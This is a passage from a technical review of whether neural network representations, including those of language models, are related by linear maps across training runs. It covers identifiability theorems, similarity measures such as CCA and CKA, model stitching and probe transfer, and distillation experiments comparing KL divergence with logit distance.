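|u − v| / (1 + L) ≤ |r(u) − r(v)| ≤ (1 + L) |u − v|

If L = 0, r preserves distances exactly, and if L = 0.1, it stretches them by at most 10%. The function r must also be smooth and send different hidden vectors to different outputs. The hidden vectors must fill a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

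Now suppose that two training runs reach the minimum loss and that this guarantees equal outputs. Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a rigid map U, made up of rotations, reflections and translations, such that for almost every input

|h′(x) − U(h(x))| ≤ c_d √(2L + L²) D

Here D is the largest distance between two hidden vectors, and c_d is a constant that depends only on the dimension of h.

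The proof takes a hidden vector forwards through the later layers of the first network, then backwards through those of the second. Since the two networks have the same output, this gives the second network's hidden vector for the same input. Each of these two steps changes short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so together they change them by a factor of at most (1 + L)², or 1 + 2L + L². Convexity extends this bound to long distances. By a 2001 theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, which must be rigid.

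The guarantee is very weak unless L is tiny. Nelson and colleagues give c_3 as about 18.8. In three dimensions, the bound is smaller than D only if L is below about 0.0014, so the later layers must stretch distances by less than 0.14%. To guarantee an error below a tenth of D, L must be below about 0.000014. The constant never falls as the dimension rises, so the requirement is at least as strict for a layer with 768 dimensions.

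Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to language models by treating the embedding f(x) as the output. But the proof requires the two runs to have equal outputs, and their embeddings are equal only up to a matrix A. If A doubles one coordinate, the map from one network to the other includes that doubling, so no rigid map will fit. For layers as wide as the embedding, the argument can still show that h and h′ are approximately related by a linear map. One could also take the log ratios as the outputs, since these are equal across the two runs, but then the unembedding matrix would also have to preserve distances.

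Two other assumptions fit language models badly. Texts are discrete, so the hidden vectors of all texts up to a given length are isolated points and not a convex set. Also, most language models are transformers, whose later layers combine vectors from many token positions. The vector at a single position therefore doesn't determine the embedding, so h(x) has to include the vectors at every position.

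### Experiments on earlier layers

Nelson and colleagues first tested their prediction on networks whose distortion they could control. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each autoencoder compressed an image to two numbers, and a three-layer decoder reconstructed the image from them. The weight matrices were orthogonal, so they preserved lengths or shrank them, and the activation function multiplied negative values by a "leak" α. The decoder's distortion factor, 1 + L, is therefore at most 1/α³. The network is linear when α = 1, and the bound becomes infinite when α = 0.

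They trained ten pairs at each of six values of α and discarded 11 of the 60 pairs because they reconstructed the images poorly. After the best rigid alignment, the average distance between the two sets of compressed vectors fell toward zero as the measured distortion fell, even though networks with less distortion reconstructed the images less well. Training a separate model for each digit gave similar results. The agreement was better than the theorem guarantees. With α = 0.9, the architecture ensures only that L is at most 0.37, and for that value the theorem allows an error of more than twice D.

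A second experiment compared pairs of existing models, which were two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model; two runs of ResNet-18; and masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct images from partly hidden versions. Each score below is the average distance between matched vectors after alignment, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors in the space.

| Models compared | Reordering only | Rigid map and scaling | Linear map |
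|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Only the masked autoencoder experiments test the new theorem. For Pythia and ResNet-18, Nelson and colleagues used the last hidden layer, which the older theorem about linear maps already covers when the diversity condition holds. In the masked autoencoders, a rigid map gives roughly half the error of simple reordering, as hoped. But a general linear map cuts the remaining error by half to two thirds, so the two spaces also differ by stretching, which a rigid map cannot correct.

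Part of that improvement is automatic, because a linear map has about twice as many adjustable parameters as a rigid one and the researchers scored each map on the models' own training data. Dividing by the largest distance also makes the errors look small, because a few outlying vectors can make that distance much larger than the typical one. Nelson and colleagues also tried using independent component analysis to remove the remaining rotation.

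### Testing the premise about distances

Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their assumption about distances is hard to test. One can measure the distortion at a single hidden vector from the singular values of the Jacobian of r, which show how much r stretches or shrinks small steps in different directions. These values all equal 1 if r preserves distances. Nelson and colleagues cite research suggesting that common techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, push them towards 1.

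However, L describes the worst distortion anywhere in the space. Finding a singular value of 2 in the Jacobian at a single hidden vector would refute the premise, because L would then be at least 1, which is far too large for the theorem to be useful. Even thousands of singular values close to 1 would not confirm the premise, because the distortion could be larger elsewhere. A researcher who has found a direction in a middle layer of a language model will learn more by comparing that layer directly with the same layer in a second training run.

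## Measuring linear agreement between trained networks

Comparing one layer across two networks takes only a few lines of code, but the score is easy to misread because it can be perfect for networks with nothing in common and zero for networks that make identical predictions.

### From vectors to a score

The researcher runs both networks on n inputs, ideally ones that neither saw in training, and records the vectors at the same layer. A language model gives one vector per token, so a few thousand sentences can supply tens of thousands of vectors. The first network's vectors become the rows of a matrix X with p columns, and the second's become the rows of a matrix Y with q columns. Subtracting each column's mean removes any constant offset between the networks.

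The researcher then fits a linear map on some of the inputs and scores it on the rest. Next, the researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each row of X is paired with the vector for a different input, and repeats the calculation. Any agreement that remains comes from the flexibility of the map. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) compared text embedding models this way, fitting the map on 10,000 texts and scoring it on 2,000 others, with a shuffled control.

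The simplest score is the regression R²:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

Here B is the p-by-q matrix fitted by least squares, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. R² is 1 if Y is exactly a linear function of X, and 0 if the map predicts Y no better than its mean does. It can be negative on new inputs. The score depends on which network predicts the other, since a network with 1,600 dimensions might perfectly predict one with 768 when the reverse is impossible.

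Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two networks alike. It looks for a weighted sum of the first network's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ1. It then looks for the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ2, and continues until the narrower network has no dimensions left. The mean canonical correlation is the average:

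(ρ1 + … + ρk) / k, where k is the smaller of p and q

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a compact way to compute canonical correlations. Let the columns of Q_X be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of X, and define Q_Y in the same way. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. An invertible linear map changes X but not the space its columns span, so the correlations are unaffected by exactly the linear maps that predictions leave undetermined.

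R² and the mean canonical correlation can differ widely, because R² gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose the first network has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The second network matches the first coordinate but has random noise in place of the other. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. But the matching coordinate holds 100/101 of the variance, so the R² for predicting the first network from the second is 0.99. If the researcher's English direction is the small coordinate, the second network's vectors can't predict it, despite the high R². Anyone interested in a single direction w should also measure how well the second network's vectors predict w·f(x).

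### Too few inputs, too few components

A map with many adjustable entries can fit unrelated data. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a similarity score is unchanged by invertible linear maps, it is the same for all representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and whose vectors are linearly independent. An invertible matrix can send any n linearly independent vectors to any other n linearly independent vectors, so under these conditions even two networks with nothing in common get a perfect score.

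Scores rise well before that limit. If X and Y are unrelated and the researcher scores the map on the inputs used to fit it, R² averages p/(n − 1). With 768 dimensions, this is 0.77 for 1,000 inputs and 0.08 for 10,000. *NinaXander* (2026), a study that combines frozen language models from different architecture families, acknowledges the problem for a 4,096-dimensional map fitted and scored on the same 22,400 vectors. By this formula, unrelated vectors would give an R² of about 0.18 under ordinary least squares.

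Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed discarding the noisiest directions before running CCA. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, finds the principal components of each network's vectors, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. It keeps enough components to cover 99% of the variance, runs CCA on those, and averages the correlations. The discarded directions often matter little to the network's task. In a 512-neuron layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the top 25 directions SVCCA found gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

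However, the score is no longer invariant to linear maps once components are discarded. For example, dividing the first coordinate of the network with standard deviations of 10 and 1 by 100, and multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding by 100, gives a second network with the same predictions. The larger coordinate holds just over 99% of the variance in each network, so SVCCA keeps only the first coordinate of the original network and only the second coordinate of the new one. These are unrelated, so the score is 0, although the mean canonical correlation without truncation is 1. Yao, Li and Liu explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that ranking directions by variance requires an inner product, which a general linear map does not preserve.

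Kornblith and colleagues concluded instead that a useful similarity score should not be invariant to all linear maps. They trained ten convolutional networks from different random weights and tried to find each layer's counterpart in another network by picking the most similar layer. The method identified the right layer 1.4% of the time with mean canonical correlation, 9.9% with SVCCA, 45.4% with regression and 99.3% with their own score, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the inner products between the representations of inputs in one network with those in the other, so rotations and uniform scaling don't change it, but other linear maps can. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every score did reasonably well.

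CKA works well for matching layers, but it is a poor test of linear identifiability. In the example above, two networks that make the same predictions have a CKA of about 0.02.

### The first experiments

Roeder and colleagues first tested their theorem on a simulated problem in which all the conditions hold. The inputs came from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and each input's angle around the origin determined which of 18 classes it belonged to. The embeddings also had two dimensions, so three classes would have been enough for the diversity condition. To ensure that a perfect fit was possible, they trained one network on these classes and used its predictions as the true labels for two new networks of the same design. The mean canonical correlation between the new networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. Chance agreement is not a serious concern here because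 the embeddings have only two dimensions.

Roeder and colleagues then trained contrastive networks on CIFAR-10. Each network saw a patch from the top half of an image and had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half among patches from other images. The embeddings had 64 dimensions. Agreement between independently trained networks rose during training. It also rose with the amount of training data and with the number of hidden units per layer, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. The results for data and width were averaged over five pairs of networks. Neither data nor width appears in the theorem, so these two trends support it only on the plausible assumption that more data and larger networks bring the two runs' predictions closer together.

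In the last experiment, Roeder and colleagues compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 in all six pairings. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and recorded the vectors at every token in the last hidden layer and three earlier ones. They then applied SVCCA with 16, 64, 256 and 768 components. The models' last layers agreed much more closely than their earlier layers did, with a mean correlation that approached 1.

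The experiment shows that the leading directions of the four models agree closely. Roeder and colleagues call this strong evidence of linear identifiability, but their theorem does not predict the agreement, because it does not cover comparisons between models that differ in dimension, as these four do.

They do not report a shuffled control, but chance is unlikely to explain scores near 1. Even with only one vector per sentence, shuffled pairs would have a typical canonical correlation of about 0.6 at 768 components, and with one vector per token it would be much lower. The models also share a vocabulary and training data, so they are more likely to agree than models from different developers.

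### Why embeddings and unembeddings need a joint test

If the matrix A relates two models' embeddings, then equal predictions require A⁻ᵀ to relate their unembedding differences. CCA scores the embeddings and the unembeddings separately, so it cannot detect a mismatch between the two maps. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the outputs y0, y1 and y2 had logits 0, 2 and 1, and y1 was the most likely, with a probability of 0.67. Reversing the sign of every unembedding while keeping the embeddings fixed changes the logits to 0, −2 and −1, and y1 becomes the least likely output, with a probability of 0.09. The mean canonical correlation between the original and modified models is still 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings.

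In a 2026 study of models whose predictions nearly agree, Nielsen and colleagues define a measure of dissimilarity that is zero only if a single matrix A satisfies both equations. A researcher can also test the match directly by fitting A on the embeddings, using it to convert one model's embeddings, and applying the other model's output matrix to the results. If the converted embeddings are compatible with that output matrix, the hybrid should make sensible predictions.

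### Linear maps between current language models

Gorbett and Jana ran this hybrid test on 34 pairs of language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They fitted each map on 4,000 examples, which gave about 1.55 million pairs of token vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models split text differently, so Gorbett and Jana paired tokens by where each one ends in the text.

On 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, Qwen scored 70% on its own and 68% when its vectors passed through Llama's output matrix. Llama's score fell from 58% to 48% when its vectors passed through Qwen's. But multiple-choice questions are a weak test of agreement across the whole space, because the map only has to keep four answer letters apart. Qwen also scored 68% through the output matrix of Gemma-3-270M, a small model that scored 22% on its own, no better than guessing.

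Writing free text is a harder test, and hybrids did much better at it when the two models split text into similar tokens. Gorbett and Jana measured how often two models' tokens match at corresponding positions in the same text. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, this match rate correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the hybrid's writing. All the good hybrids had match rates of at least 0.67, and all the failures had rates of 0.24 or lower. This fits the theorem, which requires the two models to have the same outputs. Even the good hybrids wrote worse than ordinary models, with human ratings of 3.0 out of 5 compared with 4.5 for the better unmodified models.

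Gorbett and Jana also repeated the multiple-choice test at different depths. Accuracy was zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and they conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. Their test doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because they map a middle layer of one model to a middle layer of the other and then apply the output matrix, skipping the second model's remaining layers. The second model's own middle-layer vectors would probably fail this test too.

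Other studies do find linear agreement in earlier layers:

- *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) compares Llama-3.2-1B with Qwen2.5-1.5B three quarters of the way through each network, using 50 factual questions. The R² was 0.30, against −0.24 after shuffling.
- *Beyond Language* (2026) gives mean canonical correlations for ten pairs of models, from 0.79 for GPT-2 XL and Llama-8B to 0.92 for two sizes of Qwen. These scores describe a subspace selected for reasoning that does not depend on the format of the input, so the full representations may agree less.
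- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tests the use that matters most to someone with a probe. A linear map carried probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, where they were about as accurate as probes trained there. Another map, from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, carried over directions that switch the language of a response.

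Particular directions can therefore transfer successfully even when R² is moderate. R² may also be a poor guide to which transfers will work. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* cites a study by Armstrong and colleagues in which R² was almost uncorrelated (about −0.07) with how often an intervention corrected the model's behaviour.

If two models are related by a single matrix, a map fitted on one kind of text should also work on another. Gorbett and Jana tested this with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They trained a classifier on one model's vectors, then gave it another model's vectors through a map fitted on Wikipedia articles and film reviews. Accuracy fell from about 92% to between 71% and 86% on news topics, and from about 96% to between 58% and 66% on TREC, a set of short questions sorted by type. Gorbett and Jana emphasise how much accuracy remains and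 conclude that the map is largely independent of the task. But the losses on TREC are too large to ignore. Either no single matrix relates these models, or the articles and reviews varied too little in the directions that distinguish types of question for the map to be accurate there. Because of the second possibility, a researcher who wants to transfer an English direction should fit the map on text in several languages.

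### How close the maps are to rotations

The theorem allows any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions a thousandfold. If the matrices between real models are nearly rotations, they also approximately preserve angles and relative lengths. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested this on 56 cross-family pairings of 17 language models from five families.

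They compared the effects of directions in activation space rather than comparing embeddings directly. For each word and layer, they computed the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, at that position or later. At the final layer, this is essentially the word's unembedding. They fitted a map from one model's directions to the other's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. For each test word, they added the mapped direction to the second model's activations and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They then compared these changes with those produced by the second model's own direction for the word. The table gives the average rank correlation, which was no higher than zero when they shuffled the words.

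| Depth in the network | Rotation | Rotation with rescaling | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 87% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A rotation achieves about 92% of the best linear map's score. The map in the middle column equalizes the variances of the first model's principal components, rotates them, and then rescales them to match the variances of the second model's components. This closes almost all of the remaining gap, so beyond a rotation, the two models differ mainly in how much variance each has along its principal components.

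Murphy and Brostow suggest a partial explanation. Language models normalise the length of their activations before each layer, and only a rotation with uniform scaling can pass through this step unchanged. Stretching a model's activations more in some directions than in others would therefore change what it computes. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that this cannot explain why two independently trained models should differ by a rotation.

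Other results also suggest that linear maps between trained networks can be close to rotations. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a 2021 study by Csiszárik and colleagues found that rotations align the later layers of convolutional networks as accurately as general linear maps do. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a linear map between two models' unembeddings and uses it to transfer steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If A maps one model's activations to the other's, then A⁻ᵀ maps the unembeddings. The two matrices are equal only if A is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), so the success of the transfer suggests that A is not far from orthogonal, at least in the directions tested.

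A rotation can work well in practice and still leave most of the variance unexplained. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained separately on different languages. At layer 8, the error left after the best rotation was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors themselves, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.14 to 0.38. Yet neither a general linear map nor a small neural network retrieved matching texts better than the rotation did. Between 68% and 74% of the error lay outside the 50 directions in which the target vectors vary most, where it apparently had little effect on retrieval.

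The difference between a rotation and a general linear map matters when a researcher moves a direction from one model to another. A probe transforms by A⁻ᵀ, as the English direction did, but a steering vector is a displacement of the activations and transforms by A. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) keeps the rules separate and uses a rotation as a control, because both rules then give the same vector. With the unequal stretching that Murphy and Brostow measured, the rules give different vectors, so a probe direction transferred as if it were a steering vector will be somewhat misaligned.

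## Allowing for predictions that are close but not equal

Two training runs of a large network never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem about linear maps does not apply to them directly. To use it on real networks, we would need to know that networks with nearly equal predictions have representations that are nearly linearly related. Whether this holds depends on how we measure the gap between two sets of predictions, and the measure that ordinary training minimises is a poor one for this purpose.

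### KL divergence and training loss

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input x and two models p and p′, it is

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_y p(y | x) log [ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ]

The divergence between two models is the average of this sum over all inputs. It is zero only if the models make the same predictions.

If the data come from p, the cross-entropy of p′ equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p. The entropy measures how uncertain the output is even for someone who knows p, so training cannot reduce it. The KL divergence is therefore the excess loss. A model whose loss is 0.01 above the minimum has a KL divergence of 0.01 from p.

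The formula weights each output's log ratio by the output's probability, so large disagreements about rare outputs add little to the KL divergence. Suppose one model gives an output a probability of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and a second output has the remaining probability in each model. The two log probabilities for the rare output differ by 6.9, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The proof of linear identifiability, by contrast, weights the log ratios of rare and common outputs equally. According to Nielsen and colleagues in the 2026 paper, this mismatch is why a small KL divergence does not imply similar representations.

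### Rearranging the clusters

Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings. Such pairs of models exist whenever the embeddings have dimension d ≥ 2 and there are at least d + 1 outputs.

The construction starts with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length. Its embeddings form clusters, each closer in direction to one unembedding than to any other. The second model permutes the unembeddings and moves each cluster with its own unembedding, keeping the angle between them the same. Lengthening all the unembeddings in both models then concentrates nearly all the probability for each input on one output, which is the same in both models, so the KL divergence between the models approaches zero. The lengthening doesn't change the embeddings, so they remain just as far from a linear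 relationship.

For example, suppose the inputs fall into four equally common groups, where group 1 has y1 as its most likely output, group 2 has y2, and so on. The unembeddings have length s. The second model swaps the positions of the third and fourth clusters.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of group 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Embedding of group 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Embedding of group 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
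| Embedding of group 4 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Unembedding of y1 | (s, 0) | (s, 0) |
| Unembedding of y2 | (0, s) | (0, s) |
| Unembedding of y3 | (−s, 0) | (0, −s) |
| Unembedding of y4 | (0, −s) | (−s, 0) |

No matrix maps the first model's embeddings to the second's. Such a matrix would have to leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so it would be the identity, but group 3 is at (−1, 0) in the first model and (0, −1) in the second. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings is 0.5, whatever the value of s.

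For group 1, the logits of y1 to y4 are s, 0, −s, 0 in the first model and s, 0, 0, −s in the second. The models differ only in which output is least likely, and the same is true for the other groups. When s = 3, both models give the right output a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence is 0.13. When s = 10, the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is 0.0005.

Suppose that groups 1 and 4 are English text and groups 2 and 3 are French. In the first model, the direction (1, −1) separates the two languages, with a score of 1 for English and −1 for French. In the second model, English text lies at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and French text at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the English points from the French points, because both pairs have their midpoint at the origin. A researcher who found a direction separating English from French in the first model would find none in the second,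 although the two models' predictions are almost indistinguishable.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more thoroughly permuted pair and increased the length of the unembeddings:

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

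The divergence falls by a factor of almost 9,000, while the correlation stays near 0.001.

The same construction applies to training loss. If every input in a dataset has exactly one correct label, both models' losses approach zero as the unembeddings grow, because the label entropy is zero. Two networks can therefore fit such a dataset almost perfectly even if no linear map relates their embeddings. Training can also drive networks towards this regime, since gradient descent keeps widening the gap between the logits of possible and impossible outputs.

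Comparing only the embeddings can also hide the problem. In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues build two models with eight outputs and identical embeddings. The second model swaps the unembeddings of y5 and y6, and those of y7 and y8. The first model gives y5 and y6 equal probabilities whenever it favours either of them, and does the same for y7 and y8, so the swaps hardly change the predictions (the KL divergence is about 0.002). The mean canonical correlation is 1 for the embeddings but 0.67 for the unembeddings.

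### A pair of image classifiers

These are constructed models, and training might never produce anything like them. To find out, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. The images of each class formed a cluster. Some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but the positions of others changed. In one run, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

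The rearrangement resembles the one in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two networks was not small. It was about 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, larger than any value in the simulation above. For comparison, a network that guessed uniformly among ten classes would have a loss of only 2.30. The experiment therefore shows that equal performance does not ensure similar representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Equal performance does not even ensure similar predictions, as *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) points out. For instance, two classifiers can have the same loss but misclassify different images.

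Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. The clusters must fit around a circle, where each has only two neighbours, so the order they settle in matters a great deal. A network with hundreds of dimensions can put a class near several related ones. The experiment does not show how often such networks rearrange their clusters.

### A distance that counts rare outputs

Nielsen and colleagues proposed a different way to compare predictions, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each model, the log ratio of the probability of an output y to that of the reference y0 is divided by its standard deviation across inputs. The difference between the two models' scaled log ratios has variance 2(1 − r) across inputs, where r is the correlation between the log ratios, so if the difference is the same for every input, the log ratios are perfectly correlated.

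The distance applies this idea to the log probabilities of y and y0 separately, then repeats it with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged, and takes the largest resulting standard deviation. (Two further terms, with a very small weight, ensure that the distance is zero only when the predictions are equal.) It doesn't weight outputs by their probability. In the simulation above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply.

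If the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. This measure cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions, compared with a distance of about 1.55 for the CIFAR-10 pair, and about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. The distance is also a maximum, and its calculation has to include every output but one, so a single rare output can determine its value. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and think a tighter one is possible.

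They did find that wider networks agree more closely. They trained small networks to classify points in the plane by angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings. The hidden layers had between 16 and 256 units, and each setting had 20 random starts. Among the networks with over 90% accuracy, the average distance between runs fell as the width increased, and so did its spread. The representations also became more similar, even where the distances were too large for the theorem to explain it. Roeder and colleagues had seen a similar trend with width in contrastive networks. The theory does not explain why width should help, and classifying points in the plane is very different from modeling language.

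### The logit distance

The 2026 paper replaces this measure with a simpler one. First shift each model's unembeddings so that their average is zero, which leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the logits for each input average zero too. Let u(x) be the list of all the first model's logits for x, and u′(x) the second's. The logit distance d_logit is defined by

d_logit² = average over x of |u(x) − u′(x)|²

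The distance is the sum of the squared differences between matching logits, averaged over inputs. The linear ambiguity does not change any logit, so it does not affect the distance. The distance is zero only if the predictions are equal.

In the example with four groups, the squared logit distance is 2s². As s rises from 3 to 10, it grows from 18 to 200, while the KL divergence shrinks from 0.13 to 0.0005.

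Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small logit distance does imply linear agreement:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (d μ_d)

Here μ_d is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. It measures how much the logits vary in the direction where they vary least, out of the d directions available to them. If the embeddings or unembeddings barely extend in some direction, μ_d is tiny and the bound is weak. The diversity condition only requires μ_d to be positive (strictly, a positive μ_d also requires the embeddings to span all d dimensions after subtracting their mean), but the bound depends on how large μ_d is. The same bound holds for the unembeddings.

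The proof uses least squares to predict the first model's embeddings from the second's. Whatever part of f(x) the second model's embeddings cannot predict also affects the first model's logits, because these are linear in f(x). The second model's logits are linear in f′(x), so they cannot match that part. If ρ1 to ρd are the canonical correlations in decreasing order, and μ1 to μd are the eigenvalues in decreasing order, this argument leads to

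(1 − ρ1²)μ1 + … + (1 − ρd²)μd ≤ d_logit²

Replacing every eigenvalue with the smallest one gives the bound on the mean.

In the four-group example, μ_d is s², so the bound is 1 − 2s²/(2s²) = 0. The true mean canonical correlation is 0.5, so the bound is correct but uninformative. With s = 3, a squared logit distance of 1.8 or less would ensure a mean canonical correlation of at least 0.9.

A version of the inequality also applies to models of different dimension, which the original theorem does not cover. This version sets the missing correlations to zero and computes the eigenvalues without subtracting the mean logits. If the second model has only d′ dimensions, its squared logit distance from the first is at least the sum of all but the d′ largest eigenvalues. For example, the squared logit distance between a 768-dimensional model and a 1,600-dimensional one is at least the sum of the 832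 smallest eigenvalues.

Nielsen and colleagues also bound a measure of dissimilarity that tests embeddings and unembeddings together. For each choice of a reference and d other outputs, they compute the matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ from the proof of linear identifiability, use it to convert the second model's embeddings, and record the squared error. When the predictions differ, different choices of outputs give different matrices, so they average the error over all of them. The square root of this average is at most

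√(2d / (K − 1)) × d_logit / σ

where K is the number of outputs and σ is the smallest singular value of L for any choice of outputs. With 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, one badly chosen set of tokens could make σ minute.

### Whether a concept carries over

The most useful result for people who use probes is about concepts. Nielsen and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded if a linear probe followed by a softmax gives exactly the right probability for each of the concept's values, such as "English" and "not English". The probe has one weight vector for each value. Let W be the matrix whose columns are these vectors, and let G be the matrix whose columns are the first model's unembeddings. The unembeddings span the space, so each weight vector is a weighted sum of unembeddings, and W = GC for some matrix C.

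This makes the probe's scores a linear function of the logits. To build a probe for the second model, use the same C with that model's unembeddings. The two probes' scores differ by Cᵀ(u(x) − u′(x)), plus nothing else, since the bias terms are the same. A KL divergence is never more than half the squared difference between the scores, so the best probe on the second model has a KL divergence from the true concept of at most

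½ ‖C‖² d_logit²

where ‖C‖ is the largest factor by which C can stretch a vector. If ‖C‖ is 2 and the squared logit distance is 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.2. A probe along a direction that the unembeddings barely cover needs large entries in C, which weakens the bound. The English direction is therefore more likely to survive if it strongly affects the logits.

### What a small KL divergence does imply

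A small logit distance forces the KL divergence to be small, because d_logit² is always at least twice the divergence. The reverse requires a lower limit on the probabilities. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, and τ is below 1/3, then

d_logit² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

For τ = 0.00001, the factor in brackets is about 53 million. At a KL divergence of 0.01, which would ordinarily be a close match, the bound allows a squared logit distance of up to 530,000. With ten outputs, the squared logit distance is already below about 1,330, because the lower limit on the probabilities keeps every log probability between −11.5 and 0. The bound therefore adds nothing unless the divergence is below about 0.000025.

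Suppose two models give a rare outcome the probabilities 2τ and τ. The log probabilities differ by log 2 however small τ is, but the KL divergence is less than 1.4τ. Any general bound on the difference in log probabilities in terms of KL must therefore contain a factor of roughly 1/τ, so a better proof would not help much. Nielsen and colleagues show that the same is true of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL.

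Some other training objectives do not have this problem. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that pulls together the embeddings of related inputs while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. It assumes that Gaussian latent variables produced the data and that the variables behind two related inputs have correlation r. If the loss term that pulls embeddings together is within δ of its minimum and the coordinates are exactly uncorrelated with equal variance, the average squared distance between the embeddings and a rotation of the latent variables is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2r(1 − r)). With r = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.02. The result depends on strong assumptions about the data and does not cover models with a softmax over outputs.

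### Distillation experiments

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The usual loss is the KL divergence between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, the squared logit distance and the sum of absolute differences between logits. They used three datasets:

- a synthetic problem with seven classes and two-dimensional embeddings
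- CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, with 50-dimensional embeddings
- SUB, a set of synthetic bird images with 33 classes, with ten-dimensional embeddings

Each image in SUB also has one of 33 annotated attributes, such as the colour of the bird's crest. The SUB teachers learned to make both the class and the attribute linearly readable from their embeddings. The researchers trained five teachers for each dataset and five students of each kind for each teacher. The table gives average results on test data. Concept accuracy is how often a linear classifier on the student's embeddings identifies the attribute.

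| Dataset and student's loss | Class accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, KL | 0.999 | 0.580 | |
| Synthetic, absolute logit difference | 0.999 | 0.999 | |
| Synthetic, squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 | |
| CIFAR-100, KL | 0.480 | 0.515 | |
| CIFAR-100, absolute logit difference | 0.492 | 0.767 | |
| CIFAR-100, squared logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 | |
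| SUB, KL | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| SUB, absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| SUB, squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

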